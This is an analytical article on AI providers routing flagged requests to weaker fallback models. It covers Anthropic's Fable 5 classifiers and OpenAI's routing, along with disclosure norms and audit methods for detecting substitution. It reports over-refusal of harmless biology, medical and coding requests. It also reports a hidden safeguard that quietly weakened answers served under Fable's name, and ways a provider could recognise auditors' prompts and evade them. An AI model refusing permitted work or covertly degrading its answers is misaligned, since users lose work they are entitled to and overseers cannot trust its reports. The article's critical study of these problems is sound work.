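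A careless tester could miss the refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes a testing tool called Inspect. *Fallbacks*, a page of the Inspect manual, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". Inspect can now stop with an error when a model refuses, or count the fallbacks in each task.

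Separately, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning on questions it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* concludes that Anthropic's measures made it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly. That is too strong if the aim is to learn what customers receive, which the blended scores measure well enough. The article also warns that a score may go out of date even if the model stays the same, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. This happened within weeks of the launch.

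### Harmless requests that Fable flagged

Most of the complaints reported in the press in June were about biology and medicine. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a screenshot of basic questions about cancer triggering a switch to a less capable model. A spokesperson told the outlet that Anthropic had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative". Silicon Canals reported that asking Fable what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease) triggered a switch to Opus. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database software Redis, complained in a post reproduced by Reece (2026) that the filters often blocked "even medical questions".

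Programmers also triggered the cybersecurity classifier. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026) reports that asking Fable for a security audit set off the safeguards. That request is less clearly harmless than the prion question, because an attacker could use the same list of weaknesses that a developer needs in order to fix them.

Other examples are harder to explain. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which draws on reporting by Fast Company, mentions flagged requests about a résumé, a shopping list and RNA data from sheep. The sheep data at least concern biology. In the other two cases, the classifiers may have reacted to something else in the conversation or in Claude's memory, since they check more than the latest message.

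Zvi Mowshowitz had a much better experience. He wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he had set off the classifiers only by asking Fable about its own system card, which has long passages on biological weapons and hacking. He still wanted Anthropic to cut the 5% to 1% and then to 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

Anecdotes like these can prove that a kind of mistake happens. If Fable switches to Opus 4.8 on a question about prions, its biology classifier covers ordinary textbook knowledge, whatever the average rate. But anecdotes can't show how common the mistake is, because people post the refusals that annoyed them and not the answers that arrived normally. Mowshowitz's quiet week doesn't show how often biologists are affected either. Anecdotes are most useful when they agree with a count, as they do on biology. Vals AI met refusals on nearly 100% of its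 biology and cybersecurity questions.

### A stricter classifier in July

In June, ClaudeDevs warned that the visible safeguard would cause more false positives, but also promised that the biology and cybersecurity classifiers would trigger less often on harmless requests. The next cybersecurity change instead made harmless requests trigger the classifier more often.

Fable returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier. Anthropic had warned that the classifier would flag more routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reported complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters were blocking many software development tasks.

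Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* offers a rare comparison of the same model before and after such a change. Mercor, a company that runs its own AI benchmarks, had tested Fable in June and repeated the tests after its return:

| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration tasks | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, observability tasks | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

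Fable's score fell 19 points on observability tasks, in which a model must find faults in running software from its logs and measurements, but hardly fell on professional services tasks. Its overall score on APEX-SWE, the software engineering test, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, still 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. The new classifier may therefore have cut Fable's lead over Opus roughly in half.

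Mercor suggested that the returning model struggled with diagnosis, but it is more likely that Opus was now doing much of the diagnosing, because searching logs for the cause of a failure can look like investigating or preparing an attack. A count of fallbacks would settle the question, but Mercor did not publish one. Still, Anthropic had warned of this kind of loss in debugging, and scores barely changed elsewhere.

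### Looser biology safeguards in August

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier to replace the very broad biology filter that Fable launched with. Its engineers had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules.

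In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. This mainly helps people who ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

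The 85% is also the closest thing to a published figure for the share of flags that were wrong. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If that is right, most of the biology fallbacks in its test, probably 85% or more, were unnecessary by the company's later standard. The complaints in June were fair where they concerned ordinary users of a health chatbot.

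Anthropic did not publish the original number of fallbacks, so readers cannot calculate how many remain. The total fell by less than 85%, because that reduction applied only to biology fallbacks. If biology had caused half of all fallbacks, for example, the update would have reduced the total by about 43%.

### Fable 5.1 and the rates in September

Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that a fallback model helped with 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, or 8.6%. Anthropic had measured 20.9% for Fable 5 in June, but the two companies ran the test differently, which may explain some of the gap.

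Kryukov and Petrov (2026) also noticed an improvement. In *Agents on Rails*, they tested Fable 5.1 on programming tasks for Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and wrote that "it does security work now". The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs.

The improvement did not extend to all technical work. On SRE Bench, Vals AI needed a fallback for 195 of 262 tasks, or 74%. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running, which overlaps with the fault-finding that had gone badly in July. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% with the fallback and 10.69% when Vals AI counted the assisted tasks as failures. Kryukov and Petrov's description of the classifiers would hardly match the experience of an engineer who does this work all day.

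Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens across its index. The 8% figure from June was a share of tasks, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the rate fell. If Opus writes only the last paragraph of a long answer, the whole task counts as a fallback, but very few of the tokens do.

### The missing rate for frontier LLM development

Anthropic has not published a fallback rate for the classifier that caused the protest. Its only figure for this area is the launch estimate of 0.03% of traffic, which was for the hidden safeguard. The visible safeguard uses a different classifier setup that Anthropic expected to make more mistakes, so the old estimate is at best a rough guess at the new rate.

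Anthropic has come closest since then in its developer guide, where it states that, as of September 2026, it measured low volumes of false positives in the three categories where it charges for early refusals, including "frontier_llm". It gives no numbers. "Cyber" is not one of the three, which is consistent with the results on SRE Bench.

As with biology, low volumes may only mean that few customers do this kind of work. If Anthropic counts only out-of-scope requests as false positives, it might not count a flagged question from an academic about distributed training, because it lists distributed training as an example of restricted work. The same applies to a vaccine researcher's question about virology.

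One outside result suggests that the classifier allows a good deal of AI research. The RSI Index, a benchmark from Vals AI, tests how well models carry out language-model research and development on their own across five tasks. Fable 5.1 came first with 35.03%, ahead of Opus 5 with 32.10%, and led on four of the five tasks. It is unlikely to have done so if the classifier had passed most of the work to an Opus model. However, Vals AI did not say how often fallback occurred, and the result is for Fable 5.1 and came almost three months after researchers first complained about Fable 5.

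## What a provider should disclose when it substitutes a weaker model

In June, Anthropic's critics asked for transparency and Anthropic promised it. The word can mean at least six different things that a provider might do when a safeguard hands a request to a weaker model:

- publish the policy
- tell the user each time the safeguard acts
- name the model that answered
- give the reason
- offer an appeal
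- let outsiders check.

A provider can make some of these disclosures without the others. On 9 June, Anthropic had arguably published its policy on frontier LLM development, which appeared on page 13 of a long document, but it had made none of the other disclosures.

### What each disclosure is for and what it costs

A published policy lets people object to it, or decide whether to rely on a model before they pay for it or build on it. Evaders can learn from it which subjects the provider monitors, but most of them could guess. The larger drawback is the work of keeping the policy current. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts an undisclosed change to a safety classifier or a routing policy as a "silent update" even if the model's weights stay the same. By that standard, a provider has to revise its policy every time it retunes a classifier, and Anthropic retuned Fable's in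 both July and August.

If a provider publishes a policy but gives no notices, users know that it might substitute a weaker model but not whether it has just done so for them. That makes them suspicious even of answers that no safeguard affected. The drawback of notices is that attackers read them too, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its secrecy.

If the provider names the substitute model, the user can judge how far to trust the answer and which published test results apply to it. Once the provider has disclosed the switch, the name gives an attacker very little more information, so there is little reason to omit it. The practical difficulty is that two models may each have written part of an answer.

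Explaining why a request was flagged helps an honest user reword it or see that the classifier misread it. More detail also makes the classifier easier to evade, so it seems reasonable for the provider to name the restricted area but not the sentence that triggered the classifier.

Unlike feedback, an appeal requires somebody to decide the case and tell the user the result. That takes staff, and attackers can appeal too. An appeal matters less when the user already has a decent answer from Opus than when the provider has refused outright or restricted the whole account. A provider could reasonably limit appeals to customers whose work keeps triggering the classifiers.

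Outside checks are the most demanding item on the list, but without them everything else depends on trusting the provider. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats the model name in an API response as a claim that an auditor should keep as evidence but not accept as true. A serious check may require access to an unrestricted model or to the provider's servers, and the provider has good security reasons to limit that access.

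For every switch, a provider should supply the policy, the notice and the model's name, because these take little effort to provide. It should also name the restricted area in nearly all cases. Appeals and outside checks can cover fewer cases, but the provider should have both.

### Anthropic before and after the change

This table judges Anthropic's practice on frontier LLM development. Cybersecurity and biology already had visible fallbacks at launch.

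| Disclosure | Hidden safeguard, 9 June | Claude apps after the change | API after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Partly: in the system card but not the launch post | Yes | Mostly: default routing for each model is unpublished |
| Notice each time | No | Yes | Yes, to the developer |
| Name of the model | Fable's name on a weakened answer | Yes | Yes |
| Reason | No | General reason, no restricted area | Restricted area |
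| Appeal | No | Feedback, with no promised decision | No clear route for a single refusal |
| Outside check | No | No | No |

Labeling a weakened answer with Fable's name was accurate in a narrow sense, because Fable did write it. But a customer could not have judged that answer's quality from Fable's test scores.

Since the change in June, Anthropic discloses the switch and the name of the replacement model, and on the API it also gives the reason. The change did much less about appeals and nothing about outside checks. Abraham and Bucknall reviewed nine AI companies and found that none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering on the API was the one described in its safety tests. Only Anthropic got partial credit, for naming the fixed version it had tested. The review scored the companies on 29 questions about what they disclose after releasing a model, using Anthropic documents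 from before Fable's launch. The average was 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI got 23, Anthropic 20 and Meta 8. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, so a difference of a point or two means little.

Abraham and Bucknall did not try to measure routing, because none of the nine companies disclosed in its API responses how it had routed a request. Anthropic's fallback records now disclose this when a safety classifier causes the switch. The records give a customer a specific statement to hold the company to, though they don't prove that the named model ran.

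### Five hard cases

Anthropic's developer guide describes fallbacks as visible because the response names the model and a fallback block marks the handoff. When sticky routing sends a later question straight to Opus, the response still names the model but has no fallback block. A provider should therefore attach the model's name to every answer, not just announce when it switches. Anthropic's apps do this with labels, but API developers have to build their own.

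An app can also hide the switch from its own users, as Cursor did when it labeled Opus's work as Fable 5, even though Anthropic had told it everything it needed to know. Whoever displays Fable's name should have to tell the user about the switch. A programmer who picked Fable from a menu has been misled, while a traveler using a booking site's chat window never chose Fable and loses little by not hearing of Opus. Anthropic could require apps that display its models' names to display the right one, though enforcing that would take work and some resellers would ignore it anyway. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resale services in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check, and one endpoint sold as GPT-5 appeared to be a much smaller Chinese model.

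When a refusal has a null category, the developer learns that the request was declined but not why. Anthropic is right not to force a request into a category that doesn't fit, since a wrong reason would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. But an empty field leaves the developer unsure whether a classifier or the model itself declined the request. Anthropic could clear this up without helping an attacker by adding a standard sentence such as "A safety classifier declined this request, which fits no published category."

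The published policy has a gap on default routing, because developers learn which model answered only afterwards. Anthropic partly fills this gap by publishing a list of permitted substitutes for each model, `allowed_fallback_models`. Developers can therefore find out which models might answer, but not which one Anthropic would choose for a biology question. A dated log of routing changes would probably close the rest of the gap. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar duty to log changes to classifiers, system prompts and routing policies within a fixed time.

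The hardest case to disclose is a weakness that the provider trains into the model. No classifier acts and no other model takes over, so there is no event to report, and a notice on every answer would be useless. The provider can still describe the intended weakness in the system card and publish test results for the version that customers get, rather than internal ones. Abraham and Bucknall point out that some of the dangerous-capability scores in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Those scores are useful for judging the worst case, but they may overstate what a customer can do with the product.

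For changes after release, Abraham and Bucknall would require a new evaluation whenever a model's scores or refusals shift by more than a set amount. That could catch a trained weakness if the tests cover the affected subject. They admit that a provider could keep its scores steady on the reference tests while the model changes elsewhere.

### OpenAI's switches in ChatGPT

OpenAI had its own dispute about unannounced switches nine months before Fable's release. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI wrote that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with a user in acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". The announcement explained why a reasoning model might respond better but did not mention notifying users of the switch.

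Subscribers noticed the switches later that month. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn off the routing and that it was not particularly clear when a switch happened. One user called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Many subscribers wanted to stay with GPT-4o, an older model.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI had started testing a system that switched models temporarily, for single messages. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, he also wrote that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". The Decoder observed that the switch became obvious only if the user asked, and that the system's scope had grown from acute distress to any "sensitive or emotional topics".

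Turley's reply gave users a clearer policy and a way to learn the model's name, but it did not announce automatic notices or a way to turn switching off. By the six-part list, OpenAI had published the policy and a reason in general terms. Users still had to discover each switch themselves, and those who didn't suspect one had no reason to ask.

Unlike Anthropic, which chose Opus because it was less capable, OpenAI presented its substitute as better suited to the conversation. A user in distress might also find a notice about model routing cold or alarming. That is a reason to use a small label under the answer instead of a banner, but it doesn't justify showing the wrong name to a subscriber who chose a particular model.

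### OpenAI's switches in Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, and that its safeguards included automated monitoring. When it announced a program for trusted security professionals, OpenAI acknowledged that a request to find vulnerabilities in one's own code could come from a defender or an attacker.

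A week later, a paying user found that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on Codex's logs, saw that GPT-5.2 was answering, and reported this on the forum Hacker News in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The logs don't show why the model changed.

By the end of April, flagged users could apparently see the switch. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post, describes a notice inside the product and a model name in the response logs. Either OpenAI added the notice after February or the user on Hacker News missed it. Repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests. The post also mentions dozens of reports of mistaken flags on the project's public issue tracker.

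OpenAI had changed its approach again by June. Its help page for GPT-5.6 describes an extra safety check that delays the answer and shows the user a message about the check. OpenAI may offer a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, which the user can decline. If the check fails, the user sees "This content can't be shown."

On the same page, OpenAI writes that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". No other laboratory seems to have come closer to Anthropic's promise, and OpenAI's is stronger in one respect, because the user chooses whether to switch. It is also narrower, because "through this control" leaves OpenAI free to switch models by other means, and the promise covered ChatGPT only as a future plan.

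OpenAI is more open than Anthropic about the role of a user's history. It tells users that a run of risky requests can cause extra checks on every request they make to certain models, even on harmless subjects. But its newer message gives less of a reason than the old one, mentioning only additional safety checks instead of "possible cybersecurity risk" or "possible biological safety risk".

Users who think OpenAI has made a mistake can click thumbs-down or write to support. Clicking thumbs-down does not lift the checks. For support requests, OpenAI lists what to include, such as the exact message, the time and the request ID, but it doesn't promise a decision, so this is not quite an appeal either. On the API, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access after suspicious security activity, and requests then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. The developer gets notice and a reason, and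 OpenAI doesn't substitute another model.

### Anthropic's later models

Anthropic continues to document visible fallbacks for several later models. As of November, the developer guide covered Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as well as Fable 5. In the apps, Anthropic also promises a notice and a label for fallbacks involving frontier LLM development on Opus 5.5.

However, Anthropic promises only that all *fallbacks* are transparent, and the safeguard that caused the protest was not a fallback. The company could keep this promise and still introduce another safeguard of the old kind, though nothing in these documents suggests that it has. The closest it has come to a broader commitment is the June apology, and the specific pledge that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted concerned Fable 5's safeguards for one subject. Anthropic could close this gap by ruling out silent degradation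 in any model, and it would give up nothing by doing so if it has no plans to try it again.

The policy also has a new gap. On its help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that its work on reducing mistaken blocks includes "a range of account trust signals", but doesn't list them. Two people could therefore send the same request and get answers from different models. Considering the account may well be an improvement, because it can spare a known researcher a mistaken block. But a user who gets the weaker model cannot tell whether the question or the account caused the switch.

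### How outsiders test which model answers

Researchers have developed several ways to check a provider's claim about which model is answering. In most of them, an auditor sends prompts to the API and compares the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. A good test has a low false-alarm rate (the chance of accusing an honest provider) and high power (the chance of catching a dishonest one).

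The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually named their family and developer, but reliably answered questions about technical details such as size less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make one model give another's name. OpenAI can tell ChatGPT which model is active, so Turley's advice may work well enough, but the answer is still OpenAI's own statement and not an independent check.

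Statistical tests detect model substitution less reliably when a provider replaces only some answers than when it replaces all of them. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large model with answers from a compressed copy. When 20% came from the copy, a standard test of the text detected the substitution no more often than chance. Log probabilities, the model's scores for each word it might have written, gave a stronger signal, but Anthropic did not offer them on its API when they surveyed providers in March 2025.

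Newer tests are better at detecting partial substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presents IRIS, a test that prompts a model for random numbers and strings. Each model's output departs from true randomness in its own way, so the pattern can help identify the model. When a substitute wrote 30% of the answers, IRIS caught it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models that IRIS could tell apart well enough. Halving the share of substituted answers roughly doubles the number of queries the test needs.

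*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write:

1. The auditor runs the claimed model on each returned answer and records how surprising every token is, given the text before it. If the model gave a token probability *q*, its surprisal is −log *q*.
2. The auditor subtracts the surprisal that the model would expect at each position, adds up the differences and divides by their standard deviation. The result is a score *z*, which should be near zero if the claimed model wrote the answer.
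3. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together. The auditor corrects for this by adjusting one setting, the temperature, until the average score is close to zero.
4. The auditor counts the answers with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to catch a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, under ordinary user settings.

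| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on 26 honest endpoints. However, the last row shows that a substitute closely related to the claimed model can be almost undetectable, and Opus is related to Fable.

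*API-TAIL* also requires the claimed model's weights, which Anthropic does not release. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing text from a suspect reseller with text from a trusted endpoint, and its benchmark includes closed models. This test could help a customer check whether a reseller passes requests to Fable. It can't show whether Anthropic itself has substituted a model, because Anthropic runs the only endpoint an outsider would trust as a reference. Miao also found that changing the settings can trigger an alarm even when the model is the same.

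Chat app users are in a worse position than API customers to check which model answered them. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), they usually see a fixed interface and have to check afterwards, without control over settings or access to logs.

### Would a test have caught the hidden safeguard?

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic. If an auditor sent 200 requests that resembled ordinary traffic, the chance of getting at least one weakened answer would be 1 − 0.9997^200, or about 6%. The auditor would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of getting at least one, and would then have to recognize it. A single weakened answer would not stand out in tests such as API-TAIL, which detect an excess of odd answers.

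The rate is much higher for the few organizations that the safeguard affected. In the earlier example, one of them got weakened answers to 30% of its requests, the same share that IRIS can often detect. But IRIS would probably have found nothing, because a request for random digits is unrelated to training language models and would not have set off the safeguard.

Wu and colleagues explain the general problem with a provider that recognizes an auditor's questions. The provider sorts each prompt *x* with a classifier *h*, and the answer comes from

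- the claimed model *P* if *h*(*x*) = 1
- the substitute *R* if *h*(*x*) = 0.

An auditor who sends only prompts that don't trigger a substitution will always conclude that the provider is honest. Wu and colleagues are concerned with deliberate cheating, but a safeguard that switches models on one subject also affects only some prompts, even though it isn't meant to fool auditors. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also allows the chance of substitution to depend on the prompt, and notes that low substitution rates make detection much harder.

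Most audits could also miss the methods Anthropic listed, because they look for a different model and the hidden safeguard kept the same one. API-TAIL even treats an undocumented system prompt as honest variation when a provider applies it to every request, so a test of this type would, by design, not flag some kinds of prompt editing.

An auditor who knew which subject was weakened could do far better by testing only that subject. If full-strength Fable solves 80% of a set of distributed-training tasks and the weakened version solves 60%, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the auditor a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference with about 80 tasks per version. If the weakened version solves 75%, the auditor needs about 1,100 per version. A university group could afford either test but would need a full-strength model for comparison. Mythos 5 might have served, but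 only Anthropic's partners had it.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, suggest a way to manage without a clean copy. They borrowed a method from school testing that flags pupils who solve hard questions but fail easy ones. They used many models' answers to estimate the difficulty of each question in a safety benchmark. They then told models to be extremely cautious, in some runs only on one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. The method flagged at least 80% of these selective runs, at a threshold that also flags 10% of normal models.

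This is the closest published result to detecting a topic-specific weakness, but it still falls short of that. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues altered the models with an instruction and scored short answers to known safety questions. Someone would have to build a similar set of machine-learning tasks and test many models on it. A Fable that made beginner's mistakes only in distributed training might then stand out. But a model can also be weak in one subject without anyone intending it, and this kind of test can't tell whether a weakness is deliberate.

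Secure hardware could replace much of this guesswork. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can certify which software it is running. The customer then has to trust the chip maker instead of the AI company. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced throughput by less than 3% when a server handled 64 requests at once. To rule out silent degradation, the certificate would have to cover the model's weights and the software that edits prompts and alters activations. AI companies would also have to agree to offer these certificates.

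Contracts also hinder outside checks. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through bans on competing products that might extend to it. Anthropic has the second kind of restriction, and in July 2025 it cut off OpenAI's API access under its ban on competing products. Press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect people who test models in good faith for research or auditing. Anthropic could also permit such testing in its own terms, which would be the easiest way to improve the last row of the earlier table.

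### Legal duties

Providers do not seem to have a clear legal duty to tell users when a safeguard has switched models. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and adds further duties for the most powerful ones. A code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the rules depend on terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without defining them clearly, and they apply mainly to the model itself, not to the classifiers and routing policies around it. The European Commission has suggested a computing-power threshold for substantial modifications, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning.

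A hidden prompt edit uses hardly any computing power, so it would fall below that threshold. Even under a broader reading, the Act would more likely require Anthropic to document the safeguard than to notify each user.

No published analysis appears to apply consumer-protection law or US state law to the Fable 5 episode. Cai and colleagues write that undisclosed substitution breaks an "implicit contract with the user", but they cite no statute or court decision. The natural legal complaint would be that Anthropic sold answers from Fable and knowingly delivered worse ones. Anthropic could reply that it had disclosed the practice on page 13 of the system card, and a court would have to decide whether that was prominent enough. The visible fallback makes such a complaint much weaker, since the user sees Opus's name and pays Opus's price for its answer.
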